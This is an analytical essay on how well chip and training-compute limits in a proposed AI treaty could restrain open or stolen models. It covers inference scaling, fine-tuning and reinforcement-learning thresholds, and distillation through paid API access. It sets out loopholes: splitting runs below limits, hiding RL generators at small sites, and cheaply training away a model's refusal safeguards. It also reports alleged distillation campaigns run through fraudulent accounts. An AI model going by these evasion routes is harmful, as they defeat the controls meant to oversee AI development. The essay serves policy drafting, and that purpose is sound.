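Once a developer publishes a model's weights, nobody can control who has access to them. Anyone can download the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro from Moonshot AI's page for the model, *Kimi-K3.1-Pro*, on the sharing site Hugging Face. TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) describes the model as available for independent deployment. Even if a treaty forbade new releases, the best model published before the treaty would remain available to everyone.

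That model would probably be a few months behind the best closed one. Raschka puts the lag at 93 days. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) gives an estimate of about 4.4 months, based on the length of the tasks that models can complete. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* puts the lag in hacking ability at six to seven months. All three estimates compare published weights with models that companies have released to customers, so the lag behind the best unreleased models is longer. If a treaty halted training, open-weight developers could no longer close that gap by training larger models of their own.

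Running stolen weights takes the same hardware as running published ones, but fewer people have a copy. A thief usually has good reason to keep the weights secret, and if they stay secret, the harm depends on how many chips the thief has. A criminal group with two servers could run 1,500 conversations with a V3-sized model, while a government with large data centres could run a stolen model at whatever scale it liked. Chip controls would do little to restrain such a government unless they also covered what its data centres were running. This is why Plan A puts so much effort into preventing theft.

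Chip controls work best on an existing model when its weights are closed. The weights stay on chips belonging to the developer or its cloud provider, and customers only send requests and receive answers. A government that can order those data centres to shut down can take the model out of service everywhere at once. It can also require the company to refuse certain customers or cap their use. Chip controls and access controls apply to the same data centres, so they reinforce each other until the weights leak.

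### Chips still limit the quantity

Even when chip controls can't stop someone from running a model, they can still limit how much they run it. The number of chips determines how many copies can run at once, how fast they answer and how much reasoning each task gets. The amount of reasoning became much more important in September 2024, when OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1.

Lennart Heim, then a researcher at the think tank RAND, argued after o1's release that the model made chips more important for deployment. If two countries have equally good models, the one with more chips can serve more users and let the model reason for longer. On this view, an export ban still has an effect after a rival has obtained the weights.

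Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, took the argument further in a February 2025 essay, *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*. If progress came to depend on using more compute for each answer, he reasoned, publishing or stealing a model's weights would matter less, because most people who had them could not afford to use them fully. The first AI systems to match human workers would also have less impact, because they would be expensive to run and few copies would exist. But Ord also thought this shift would undermine rules based on training compute, which don't cover what happens after training. He was less sure what would happen if developers used the extra inference to train better models, since the results of that reasoning might end up in a model that is cheap to run.

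A limit on the number of chips still restricts how much work an operator can get out of a model it already has. Suppose a demanding task takes a million tokens of reasoning. The two servers in the example, generating 30,000 tokens per second between them, complete about 2,600 such tasks a day. A data centre running the same model file on 100,000 H100s at the same efficiency completes about 16 million, over 6,000 times as many.

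More inference can also make up for a smaller training run. Pistillo and Villalobos (2025), in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, estimate that using 100 to 1,000 times more compute per answer than is normally efficient can usually replace about a 100-fold increase in training compute. In mathematics and programming, the trade-off extends further, with 100,000 to a million times more inference compute replacing a 1,000- to 10,000-fold increase in training compute. They warn that these figures come from experiments other researchers designed for different purposes, and that the trade-off works only within certain limits.

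On two servers, gaining ability this way greatly reduces the number of tasks an operator can complete. An operator who wanted V3 to perform like a model with 100 times its training compute would complete between 3 and 26 tasks a day instead of 2,600. An operator with 100,000 chips could do the same and still complete tens of thousands a day. Heim's argument holds up well here, because the number of chips an operator has determines whether it can use the technique on a large scale.

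Inference is also a serious gap in treaties that limit only training. Under the MIRI draft, the owner of a declared data centre could use as much compute as it liked for inference, provided it kept every training run below 10^24 FLOP. Pistillo and Villalobos recommend that regulators take inference compute into account when they apply training thresholds. Scher and colleagues cite the reasoning models that began with o1 as an early sign that large training runs may become less essential. They think their agreement would probably be sufficient if states adopted it soon, but might not be if states waited.

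### How much compute goes into inference

The share of AI computing that goes to inference varies widely by company. The 90% estimate from Amazon's cloud division applies to a company that mostly runs models for customers. OpenAI develops its own models. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent about $7 billion on compute in 2024, of which only around $2 billion went to serving users and most of the rest went to research and experiments. A treaty that halted frontier training would therefore free up many chips, and the MIRI draft would let their owners use them for inference.

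More recent figures measure capacity rather than use. Epoch AI reported in November 2026 that the world's capacity for agentic inference, in which models carry out long tasks by themselves, had grown 4.6-fold in a year, while the total arithmetic capacity of AI chips had grown only 2.6-fold. Epoch AI now compares chips for inference using an index that includes memory and communication between chips, according to its *Our latest work*. The two growth rates imply that each unit of arithmetic capacity could support, on average, almost 1.8 times as much agentic inference as a year earlier.

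This is a problem for treaties that count H100-equivalents, because the unit measures only arithmetic speed. A cluster of newer chips could serve far more users than an older cluster with the same number of H100-equivalents. The MIRI draft's memory limit partly corrects for this, but it covers only how much the memory holds, not its bandwidth, which is how fast the chips can read it. Drafters would need to count bandwidth as well to limit the quantity of inference.

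### The falling price of a given ability

Ord's argument depends on inference remaining expensive. gu-log's *AI Inference Costs Drop 5-10x Every Year* (2026) summarises his disagreement with Epoch AI. A company can spread the cost of training over all its users, but it pays for inference with every request, so Ord expects harder problems to bring a lasting burden. Epoch AI accepts this reasoning but disputes the assumption that prices will stay high.

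The newest price data support Epoch AI. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, found that the lowest price of reaching a given score on five tests of mathematics, science and games fell about 13-fold a year. The price fell at a rate of 75-fold a year just after a model first reached a score, slowing to 4.7-fold two years later. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 could score 75% on a test of PhD-level science for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna could do the same for 0.04 cents a question.

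If the hardware requirement fell as fast as prices, two servers could do 169 times as much work of a given standard after two years, and limits on quantity would soon mean little. But prices can fall for reasons that don't help someone with a fixed set of chips, such as cheaper hardware or thinner profit margins. One reader of Roodman and Bye's article asked how far investors were subsidising the falling prices, which the figures don't show. *The Price of Progress* (2025) tries to separate these causes, and attributes only about a threefold annual improvement to better algorithms. At that rate, the two servers could do nine times as much work after two years. That still erodes the limit, but it gives drafters some time to adjust it.

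Most of this improvement also reaches users through new models. OpenAI had to train GPT-5.6 Luna, which is a different model from o3. Someone with only an old weights file benefits from better chips and software for running it, but not from models that nobody has trained. A treaty that stopped new training and research would slow the fall in prices and so protect its limits on quantity. If small training runs stayed legal and kept improving, the price of older abilities would keep falling.

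*The Price of Progress* found that the cost of running the best available models instead rose between 3-fold and 18-fold a year, as developers built larger models and let them reason for longer. Ord is therefore right about the newest abilities and Epoch AI about older ones. Chip controls can restrict who uses a frontier model heavily, but they lose that power over any particular ability within a few years. In 2023, Heim, Konstantin Pilz and Nicholas Brown described a similar pattern for training, in which better efficiency brings an existing ability within reach of more people and also lets those with the most compute move further ahead.

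### Which harms need many copies

Whether a limit on quantity helps depends on the harm a treaty is meant to prevent. For some harms, one copy of a model is enough. If a model can guide someone through the design of a pathogen, the guidance might take 10 million tokens, including reasoning and failed attempts. Two servers would generate that in under six minutes. A single copy running at 20 tokens per second would need about six days, a delay that would stop hardly any plan of this kind. Chip controls can do almost nothing here once the weights are out, so protection has to come from preventing such a model from being trained or released, or from safeguards in biology.

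Breaking into computer systems is an intermediate case. An attacker with one target may need only one copy, but each further attempt improves the odds of finding a flaw, and a program can often check whether the attempt worked. Extra inference helps most under these conditions. An attacker with 100 times as many chips can search far more software, or attack far more organisations before they repair their systems. Limits on chips don't prevent such a campaign, but they reduce its scale and give defenders more time. AI systems doing AI research also need a lot of inference, because they have to run many experiments and follow up many ideas.

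Other harms require running a model at large scale, such as defrauding millions of people in individual conversations or reading the messages of a whole population. Suppose a government wants a model of V3's size to read 5,000 tokens a day from each of 100 million people, or 500 billion tokens a day. Reading comes closer to the arithmetic ceiling than writing, because the text already exists and the chips can process many tokens together. At that ceiling, the job takes about 27 clusters of sixteen H100s, or some 430 chips. A private group would struggle to assemble that many without attracting attention, but a government could do it openly in a declared data centre, and the MIRI draft's limits on training would not prevent this.

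## How much can fine-tuning and reinforcement learning change a model below the treaty limits?

Anyone with a model's weights can run the model or train it further. Further training takes more hardware than answering questions but usually far less than pre-training. The MIRI draft bans post-training runs above 10^23 FLOP, a tenth of its limit for other training. How much this ban restrains a developer depends on the training method, because some methods achieve much more than others with the same compute.

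### Where the compute goes

Full fine-tuning adjusts all of a model's weights. Each token takes six operations per active parameter, as in pre-training, so the total computation depends on how much text the operator uses. For large models, memory is the bigger obstacle. Common training software stores about 16 bytes per parameter for the weight, its latest adjustment and running averages of earlier adjustments. DeepSeek-V3's 671 billion parameters would need 10.7 terabytes, eight times what the MIRI draft allows in an undeclared cluster. Only models of up to about 80 billion parameters would fit, unless the operator used lower-precision number formats or moved data between the chips and the servers' ordinary memory.

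Low-rank adaptation, which researchers at Microsoft introduced in 2021, gets round most of this problem. The operator leaves the original weights alone and trains a small add-on. Suppose the weights of one layer form a grid, W, with 7,000 rows and 7,000 columns. The operator trains two thin grids, B (7,000 by 16) and A (16 by 7,000), and the adapted layer uses

W + B × A

Together, B and A contain 224,000 numbers, compared with 49 million in W. The chips no longer need to store adjustments for W, so V3 takes up little more than the 671 gigabytes of its 8-bit weights and fits on two H100 servers. The amount of arithmetic falls by only about a third, from six operations per parameter to four, because every token still has to pass through the whole model. A small add-on can hold less new information than a full set of weights, so the method works best for narrow changes.

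Reinforcement learning uses compute differently, because the model produces its own training text. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) describes a typical setup. At each step the model attempts 48 mathematics problems 16 times each, writing up to 12,288 tokens of reasoning per attempt. A program checks the answers, and training makes the reasoning in above-average attempts more likely. Some chips, the generators, only run the model to produce attempts, using the same kind of software that serves customers. The others, the trainers, update the weights and send them to the generators.

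Generating a token takes two operations per active parameter and training on it takes another six, so generation accounts for a quarter of the arithmetic if the model is trained on every attempt. It accounts for much more of the chip time, because chips run less efficiently when generating text. Epoch AI assumes that chips achieve 15 to 35% of their top speed in pre-training and fine-tuning but only 5 to 20% in reinforcement learning. If chips run at 5% of top speed when generating and 35% when training, generation, which is a form of inference, takes 70% of the chip time.

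### What the limits allow

For a model with V3's 37 billion active parameters, the draft's limits work out as follows. MIRI's timings assume 8-bit numbers and 50% utilisation, while Epoch AI's percentages are relative to an H100-class chip's lower 16-bit speed.

| Compute | Training tokens | Share of V3's pre-training | Time on 16 H100s, MIRI's assumptions | Fine-tuning at Epoch AI's utilisation | Reinforcement learning at Epoch AI's utilisation |
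|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^22 FLOP (needs approval above this) | 45 billion | 0.3% | 7.3 days | 3 to 7 weeks | 5 weeks to 5 months |
| 10^23 FLOP (banned above this) | 450 billion | 3% | 73 days | 7 to 16 months | 1 to 4 years |

Most fine-tuning stays far below these limits. Pistillo and Villalobos report that it typically uses less than 1% of pre-training compute and sometimes less than 0.01%. For V3, 0.01% is 3.3 × 10^20 FLOP, which two servers could perform in about six hours under MIRI's assumptions.

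Removing a model's safeguards is one of the changes that take little compute. Developers train models to refuse certain requests, and someone with the weights can train a model to stop refusing. The model already has the relevant knowledge, so this training only has to change how it responds. Chip limits can't realistically prevent this once the weights are public.

Published figures for larger post-training runs are usually in chip-hours. *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model*, an October 2026 paper on a model for Indian languages, gives an unusually complete account. Khatri and colleagues give a figure for R1-Zero, which DeepSeek made by applying reinforcement learning directly to V3. These runs used H200 and H800 chips, which have the same top arithmetic speed as the H100, so Epoch AI's percentages give a rough estimate of the compute.

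| Run | Chip-hours | Estimated compute | Same chip-hours on 16 chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indic model, reinforcement learning | 763 | 1 to 5 × 10^20 FLOP | 2 days |
| Indic model, fine-tuning | 17,205 | 0.9 to 2 × 10^22 FLOP | 45 days |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero, reinforcement learning | 100,000 | 2 to 7 × 10^22 FLOP | 260 days |

The Indic developers also continued pre-training on about a trillion tokens. Excluding failed runs and experiments, all the stages in *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026) add up to about 53,000 chip-hours, which is probably less than 7 × 10^22 FLOP. Under the MIRI draft, a state could build a national reasoning model on an older base without reaching the draft's ban threshold, although it would need approval for the larger stages.

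R1-Zero would probably have been legal too, on the same condition, but it is a close call. Khatri and colleagues put the run at 3.75% of V3's pre-training compute, which matches the ratio of chip-hours. If the chips had worked as efficiently as they did in pre-training, the run would have used 1.2 × 10^23 FLOP, slightly above the ban threshold. A limit in FLOP can therefore allow one run and ban another of the same length on the same chips, if the first uses the chips less efficiently.

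Academic experiments need even less. *Linear Dynamics in the RLVR Training of Large Language Models* (2026) generally used one server with eight H200s for each run. That server has 1,128 gigabytes of memory, just under the draft's limit for an undeclared cluster. Adding a second would bring the total speed to the permitted maximum of sixteen H100-equivalents but exceed the memory limit.

### How much ability the compute buys

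The reinforcement learning run that produced R1-Zero was modest, but DeepSeek reported that it raised the model's score on AIME 2024, a difficult mathematics competition, from 15.6% to more than 70%. A comparably small addition to V3's pre-training would not have come close to that gain. Part of the gain came because the model learned to reason at greater length, so it also uses more compute for each answer.

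Data that Anthropic published in December 2026 suggest that R1-Zero was not a special case. The Japanese news report *Anthropic の研究* (oaoage, 2026) lists several models' pre-training loss and their scores on a general capability index. OpenAI's GPT-4o, o1 and o3 have almost the same loss (0.902 to 0.904) but score 127, 142.5 and 149. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet also have nearly equal losses and score 130, 133 and 140. GPT-4.5 has a much lower loss, 0.876, but scores only 137. OpenAI had given it about ten times more pre-training than its predecessors, according to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models*. So later training raised the scores of OpenAI's models 22 points above GPT-4o's, more than twice the 10 points gained from a much larger pre-training run.

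These figures show that pre-training alone isn't enough for judging a model under a treaty. They don't show how much pre-training compute a given amount of post-training compute can replace, because OpenAI hasn't said how much post-training each model received, and the reasoning models also had the advantage of thinking for longer during the tests. Kaplan warns that a limit on pre-training loss might push developers towards reinforcement learning, which he thinks could be more dangerous. A treaty that restricted pre-training tightly and post-training loosely would create the same incentive.

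The wider trend is consistent with this but is weaker evidence. Epoch AI found that the best score on its capability index has grown almost twice as fast since April 2024 as it did in the two years before, and notes that the change roughly coincides with the rise of reasoning models. But the acceleration began five months before OpenAI released o1, so reinforcement learning may not explain its start.

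The returns also diminish. Khatri and colleagues spent more than 400,000 chip-hours measuring how performance grows with reinforcement-learning compute, and they fitted this curve:

gain = maximum gain × 1 ÷ (1 + (C_mid ÷ C)^B)

C is the compute used so far, C_mid is the amount that yields half of the maximum gain, and B sets how steeply the curve rises. If B is 1, using ten times C_mid yields 91% of the maximum gain, and a hundred times yields 99%. The study's largest run took 100,000 chip-hours on Nvidia GB200s, which would take sixteen H100s more than a year and a half. The results closely followed a curve fitted to the first half of the run.

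Because the curve flattens, a developer can't keep improving a model indefinitely by repeating the same training, but a run small enough to fall below the treaty's limits may capture most of the available gain. The early part of a run also predicts the rest, so a developer could test training recipes on a small cluster and save a large, illegal run for the best one.

The maximum performance a model can reach through reinforcement learning depends on the training method. In one test, Khatri and colleagues used 32-bit numbers instead of less precise ones for the calculations in the model's final layer. This small change raised the estimated maximum from 52% of problems solved to 61%, which no amount of extra compute would have done with the old method. Chip controls can't limit improvements of this kind. The MIRI draft addresses them by restricting research and allowing only approved techniques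 in runs above 10^22 FLOP, but nobody would check the techniques in smaller runs.

Further training can also bring a model close to the frontier on one test while leaving it far behind on another. Cognition's *Introducing SWE-2* (2026) describes a coding model that the American company made by applying more reinforcement learning to Kimi K3, an open-weight model with 2.8 trillion parameters. K3's developer, Moonshot, had already trained it extensively in this way, but Cognition still gained 4.5 to 6 points on each of the four coding tests it lists. On FrontierCode, the score rose from 44.2% to 50.0%, within a point of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. On Terminal-Bench 4, it rose from 21.5% to 27.3%, while Fable 5.1 scored 55.8%.

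Cognition's announcement doesn't include a compute total to compare with the 10^23 limit. The run would have come under supervision regardless, because K3, like K3.1 Pro, is too large to fit on an undeclared cluster even at 4 bits per weight.

### When reinforcement learning becomes a large run again

Frontier developers have greatly increased the compute they use for reinforcement learning since 2024. Khatri and colleagues report that OpenAI used more than ten times as much for o3 as for o1, and that xAI made a similar increase between Grok 3 and Grok 4. R1-Zero's reinforcement learning used 3.75% as much compute as pre-training, so a 27-fold increase would make the two about equal.

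At least one company may have passed that point. Digital Applied (2026), a vendor's blog, reports that the coding-software company Cursor disclosed using more compute to post-train its Composer 1.5 model than was used to pre-train the base model. Digital Applied doesn't give the total. If the base model took as much compute as V3, the post-training used more than 33 times the MIRI limit.

Anthropic disclosed that most of its 2026 models took less than 10^26 FLOP. backslashN noted that this figure includes reinforcement learning, so it is a rough upper bound on the reinforcement learning compute for those models. If a developer used a tenth of that, 10^25 FLOP, for reinforcement learning, sixteen H100s would need between 100 and 400 years at Epoch AI's utilisation rates. Ten thousand H100s would need two to eight months, and a cluster of that size draws megawatts of power. Low utilisation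 makes the treaty harder to violate, because a violator needs more chips or more time for the same number of operations.

Researchers outside the largest companies already feel the effect. In *Pushing Frontiers in Open Language Model Post-Training*, Lambert (2026) says complete, frontier-level post-training is rapidly becoming less accessible because of the resources it requires, and compares it to pre-training in early 2023. Lambert runs Trillium Labs and needs funding for this kind of work, but the growth in compute supports the claim.

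Chip controls can tightly limit frontier-scale reinforcement learning but can barely limit ordinary fine-tuning. R1-Zero's training run falls between the two. An operator with 100 undeclared H100s could match its chip-hours in six weeks, and MIRI considers clusters of that size hard to find. Drafters should worry most about runs of this size, because they can turn an ordinary model into a reasoning model.

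Reinforcement learning is also harder for a treaty to control than pre-training because the chips don't all have to be close together. Generators mostly send back text instead of gradients, and they can keep working with slightly outdated weights. Khatri and colleagues got their best results by letting the trainers run up to eight steps ahead of the generators. A developer could therefore put the generators at many small sites and the trainers at a separate one.

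This is still not easy. Sending V3's 8-bit weights to a site over a one-gigabit connection takes an hour and a half, although a low-rank add-on would take much less time. Larger runs also need more sites. Completing 10^24 FLOP of reinforcement learning in a year would take 10 to 40 sites with sixteen H100s each, and 10^25 FLOP would take 100 to 400. A government could plausibly hide a few dozen pairs of servers, but hiding hundreds would be much harder, and the draft would treat all of them as one undeclared cluster.

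### One run or a running total?

The post-training limit would be much stronger if it applied to the total training a model receives, but the draft seems to apply it to each run separately. Article IV bans "any post-training run" above 10^23 FLOP, and the draft doesn't say that two runs on the same weights count toward the same limit. All further training of older models counts as post-training, so a developer couldn't resume V3's pre-training under the higher limit of 10^24 FLOP.

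Scher and colleagues include self-play and curriculum training, which both proceed in stages, among their examples of a training run. The Coalition Technical Body could therefore argue that a planned series of stages is a single run. A state that disagreed could point out that Article V expressly forbids owners from splitting up chip clusters to avoid the rules, while the article on training has no such ban on splitting up runs.

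Developers routinely save a model during training and resume later, so they could easily stop just below a limit and call the next stage a new run. American and Chinese inspectors would have to approve each stage above 10^22 FLOP, and they could refuse to let an obvious series continue. Smaller stages need no approval. On MIRI's assumptions, two servers could finish one every 7.3 days, or 50 in a year. That would give the model 5 × 10^23 FLOP of further training, five times the amount the draft bans in a single run, and the developer would have had nothing to report. A declared cluster of 10,000 H100s could finish such a stage every 17 minutes. Inspectors there might notice the pattern, but they would need a rule against it to stop it.

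The draft also leaves unclear whether the computation used to generate a model's attempts during reinforcement learning counts as training. It names reinforcement learning as a kind of training and counts "the number of mathematical operations done", which suggests that the whole process counts. But generating an attempt doesn't change any parameters, and a developer could generate the attempts in a separate building and call that inference.

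Counting generation makes only a modest difference if the developer trains on every attempt. It raises the computation for each token from six operations per parameter to eight, so a V3-sized model could train on about 340 billion tokens within the ban instead of 450 billion. The difference grows when the developer discards most of the attempts. If the model writes 16 attempts of equal length and the developer trains only on the best one, generation takes 32 operations per parameter for every token used in training. The total is 38 operations on the broad reading, which counts generation, and six on the narrow one, so the narrow reading lets the developer train on more than six times as many tokens.

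### Repairs to compute thresholds

Pistillo and Villalobos found similar gaps in domestic laws. In their main example, a developer has a model just below a regulatory threshold and wants a better one. Training a larger model from scratch would cross the threshold, but continuing to train the old one on general data might not if the law counts only the new compute. The American executive order then in force didn't specify whether fine-tuning counted. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed, would have counted fine-tuning only if the original model was already above 10^26 FLOP.

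The EU's AI Act comes closest to solving both the MIRI draft's counting problems. Its threshold applies to the "cumulative" compute used for training, and an explanatory recital includes fine-tuning and generating synthetic data before a model's release. Pistillo and Villalobos object that this may count too much, including training that makes a model safer. Regulators would also struggle to track every small change. When they wrote, the model-sharing site Hugging Face listed over a million models, including more than 80,000 modified versions of Meta's Llama.

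They propose counting fine-tuning only when it exceeds 15% of the model's original training compute, in one run or several. The figure comes from DeepMind's 2022 Chinchilla research on pre-training, in which reducing a model's loss by 2%, enough to distinguish from chance, took 14.4% more compute. They rounded this up to a 15% threshold to avoid false alarms.

The rule sensibly adds up successive runs, but the percentage is too high. The percentage is based on the assumption that further training improves a model about as much as extra pre-training would, and R1-Zero shows that reinforcement learning can do far more. At 3.75%, the R1-Zero run would not have counted. Pistillo and Villalobos themselves cite a method that greatly improved some results with only 0.1 to 1% of pre-training compute.

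A percentage limit also allows more compute as models grow. For V3, 15% is about 5 × 10^23 FLOP, five times the MIRI limit, and for a model trained with 10^26 FLOP it is 150 times the MIRI limit. MIRI's fixed limit suits large existing models better, but it would work as intended only with an explicit rule for adding up compute across runs.

Model expansion creates another gap. A developer adds new, untrained parameters to a finished model and then trains the enlarged version, which learns faster than a new model of the same size because part of it is already trained. Pistillo and Villalobos report that experiments found compute savings of 20 to 76%. Many of the experiments used small models, so the savings at frontier scale are uncertain. They propose lowering the threshold for expanded models in line with the savings. A 10^26 FLOP threshold would fall to 5 × 10^25, or to about 2 × 10^25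 if regulators assumed the largest saving.

The MIRI draft doesn't mention expansion, and its definitions can be read two ways. If the enlarged model counts as the same "AI", the training is post-training and the limit is 10^23 FLOP. But a developer could argue that the new parameters have never been trained, which fits the draft's definition of pre-training, and claim the limit of 10^24 FLOP. With a 76% reduction in compute, 10^24 FLOP would achieve as much as 4.2 × 10^24 FLOP spent on training a model from scratch, which is more than DeepSeek used for V3. Drafters could close this gap by applying the post-training limit to any model that starts from existing weights.

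To enforce that rule, or any running total, inspectors need to know which weights a run started from and how much training those weights had already received. For runs above 10^22 FLOP, the draft requires developers to submit their code and data and to hand over saved versions of the model on request, so inspectors could keep a history of each model. They would have no such history for a model that its owner trained in small stages on two undeclared servers.

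## Can distillation carry a capability past a limit on training compute?

A developer who trains a student model on a teacher model's answers can benefit from the teacher's large training run without having its weights. A limit on training compute applies to the student's run, which may take less than a thousandth of the compute used to train the teacher.

### What the student learns from

A language model writes by giving every token in its vocabulary a probability and then picking one. Anyone with the teacher's weights can read off all these probabilities. In the best-known form of distillation, which Geoffrey Hinton and two colleagues at Google described in 2015, the student learns to match them. At each position in the text, its loss is

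loss = −Σ p(v) × ln q(v)

where p(v) is the teacher's probability for token v, q(v) is the student's, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. The loss is lowest when the two sets of probabilities are the same. Hinton's version also flattens both sets first, so that unlikely tokens count for more.

Suppose a sentence begins "The capital of Australia is", and the teacher gives "Canberra" 90%, "Sydney" 6% and one other token 4%. A student that gives them 60%, 30% and 10% has a loss of 0.62, and matching the teacher exactly would lower it to 0.39. The student learns both the right answer and how plausible each wrong answer is from this one position.

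Companies that sell access to closed models mostly return only text. The student then trains on just the token y that the teacher sampled, with loss −ln q(y). Averaged over many samples, this loss equals the first formula, so text can in principle teach the student the same thing. Training on text takes more examples, because each one gives a single token instead of all the probabilities.

The most useful text for distillation is the reasoning a model writes before its answer. Wallstreetcn's *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展* (2026) reports that Anthropic tested this by training student models on the output of its own Claude Opus 4.8. Students trained on the full reasoning scored 80.4% on SWE-bench Verified, a programming test, while those trained on summaries of it scored 71.8%. Anthropic therefore has Claude summarise its reasoning for customers, but a distiller can still train a capable student on the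 summaries.

### Three compute bills

DeepSeek published the classic case of distillation in January 2025. It used its R1 model to generate most of about 800,000 examples, then trained six smaller open models on them without reinforcement learning. The one based on Alibaba's Qwen2.5-32B solved 72.6% of the AIME 2024 mathematics problems, compared with 79.8% for R1. When DeepSeek instead applied reinforcement learning directly to the same base model, the resulting model solved only 47%.

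DeepSeek didn't publish the compute for the student, but we can estimate it roughly by assuming that the examples averaged 5,000 tokens, that R1 generated four examples for every one DeepSeek kept, and that the student was trained on the set twice.

| Bill | Calculation | Compute | Does a limit on the student's run count it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training the teacher | MIRI's estimate for R1 | 4 × 10^24 FLOP | No |
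| Running the teacher | 2 × 37 billion × 16 billion tokens | 1.2 × 10^21 FLOP | No |
| Training the student | 6 × 32.5 billion × 8 billion tokens | 1.6 × 10^21 FLOP | Yes |

The student's run uses about 1/2,500 of the teacher's compute and is well below 10^22 FLOP, the level at which the MIRI draft requires approval. On MIRI's assumptions, sixteen H100s would finish it in a little over a day, and two servers could generate the examples in about six days. The run would stay legal and unreported even if the assumptions about length and waste were off by a factor of three.

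The student also started from a base model that Alibaba had trained on 18 trillion tokens, using about 3.5 × 10^24 FLOP. Without that base, 800,000 examples would have taught it very little. Distillation took little compute because two large training runs had already taken place, one for the teacher and one for the base. The draft would now ban both runs.

A developer could instead train a new student from scratch on a teacher's output, using up to the 10^24 FLOP that the draft would allow. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that distillation and similar methods reduce the compute needed by up to about ten times, so this run might match 10^25 FLOP of ordinary training. They base that estimate partly on how much smaller students are than their teachers. TinyBERT, for instance, is 7.5 times smaller than its teacher, BERT. But a student that is ten times smaller isn't necessarily as good as its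 teacher, so the comparison probably overstates the saving. In the data they chart for models of equal performance, the best students needed 60% less compute. At that rate, 10^24 FLOP would match 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP of ordinary training, somewhat less than DeepSeek used for V3.

### Distillation through paid access

A company can distill a model it doesn't own, and most of the public argument in 2026 has been about Chinese companies paying for access to American models and distilling them. In February, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of collecting over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China. In June, Anthropic told two US senators that accounts linked to Alibaba had generated another 28.8 million exchanges in about six weeks, according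 to eWeek's *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba of Extracting 28M Claude Responses* (2026).

The most detailed account is Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026). Anthropic attributes the largest campaign to Alibaba and says Alibaba used the answers to train three generations of its Qwen models. At its peak, the campaign collected nearly 3 million exchanges a day.

| Company | Period in 2026 | Exchanges alleged |
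|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | Over 151 million |
| Moonshot | May to July | Over 23 million |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | Over 12.1 million |
| Zhipu (Z.AI) | 17 days in June and July | Over 3.4 million |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | Over 400,000 |

Training even once on all 151 million exchanges could exceed the MIRI draft's limit on post-training. A model of V3's size reaches that limit after about 450 billion tokens, which is just under 3,000 tokens per exchange, and coding sessions often run longer. But a distiller would normally keep only the best examples, and Anthropic found in its own research that fewer exchanges than these companies collected already produce large gains.

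Anthropic says it traced the February campaigns through network addresses, payment patterns and details of the requests, some of which matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. It has published totals and descriptions but not the underlying records, and it competes with the companies it accuses. Other evidence supports the claim that Chinese developers distill American models, but not Anthropic's totals. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026) reports a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents, many of which openly describe training on American models' answers. In one project from 2024, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University turned about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 into 10,750 bilingual examples and trained a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model on them. If each example were 5,000 tokens long, one training pass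 over the set would take sixteen H100s about 25 minutes.

The American government has made the strongest claims. On 8 September three of its security agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI (2026), issued a joint advisory on the distillation of American models. They accused six Chinese companies of extracting billions of tokens, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge, and called distillation the core of the companies' development strategy. Parts of the advisory are hard to accept as written. Its list of teacher models for DeepSeek's V3 and R1 includes Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5, which came out months after both models, so only later versions of V3 or R1 could have been trained on their outputs.

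The agencies also call DeepSeek's widely quoted training cost of $5.6 million misleading because it leaves out the distilled data. Buying that data needn't have cost much. At $15 per million tokens, Anthropic's 2025 list price for Claude Sonnet 4's output, ten billion tokens would cost $150,000. The large cost missing from DeepSeek's figure is what American developers spent to create the teacher models.

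China's commerce ministry called the accusations groundless the next day. According to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026), the ministry called distillation a neutral and common technique, said some American companies had disclosed distilling Chinese models, and threatened countermeasures if the United States acted against Chinese firms. None of the three companies accused in February had responded when TechInformed's *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation* appeared.

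The US has so far mostly issued warnings. US officials raised the matter with Chinese regulators in Chengdu in July, AsiaOne reports. The Chinese side said it was open to acting against intellectual-property theft but promised nothing specific. The September advisory asks American companies to detect distillers, share intelligence and subtly alter the answers they give to suspects. Export controls did not cover unauthorised distillation as of June, according to *Anthropic's Alibaba fight raises a trillion-dollar question for IPO* (Osmonbekov, 2026). The November rule on remote access restricts computing power, so the sale of a model's answers is still governed by the companies' terms of service.

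### Why a distiller still needs chips and a teacher

Moonshot's experience suggests that distillation cannot replace chips. Anthropic attributes 23 million exchanges over three months to Moonshot, yet The Business Times reported that the company still expects the loss of overseas chips to slow its releases. Z.AI likewise has to train all of GLM-5.5's parameters itself, and a teacher model's answers improve the later stages of that training.

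Anthropic is only partly right to argue that extraction at scale requires advanced chips and that export controls therefore limit distillation too. Anthropic's own data centres computed Claude's answers, and a limit on Chinese hardware doesn't affect that step. The distiller does need chips to train the student and to run reinforcement learning afterwards. Some campaigns collected tasks for reinforcement learning or used Claude to grade a student's attempts, and these uses increase the work the distiller's chips have to do.

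Students also tend to perform worse than their teachers. DeepSeek's 32-billion-parameter student came within about seven points of R1 in mathematics, but on GPQA, a test of PhD-level science, it scored 62.1% to R1's 71.5%. Further training can close this gap. Pistillo and Villalobos cite work on "kickstarting", in which a student learns from teachers early on and then continues by trial and error. In one experiment, the student matched an agent trained from scratch in about a tenth of the steps and finished 42% ahead of it. This shows that a student can surpass its teachers, but not how often language models do, because the experiment used small agents in simulated environments.

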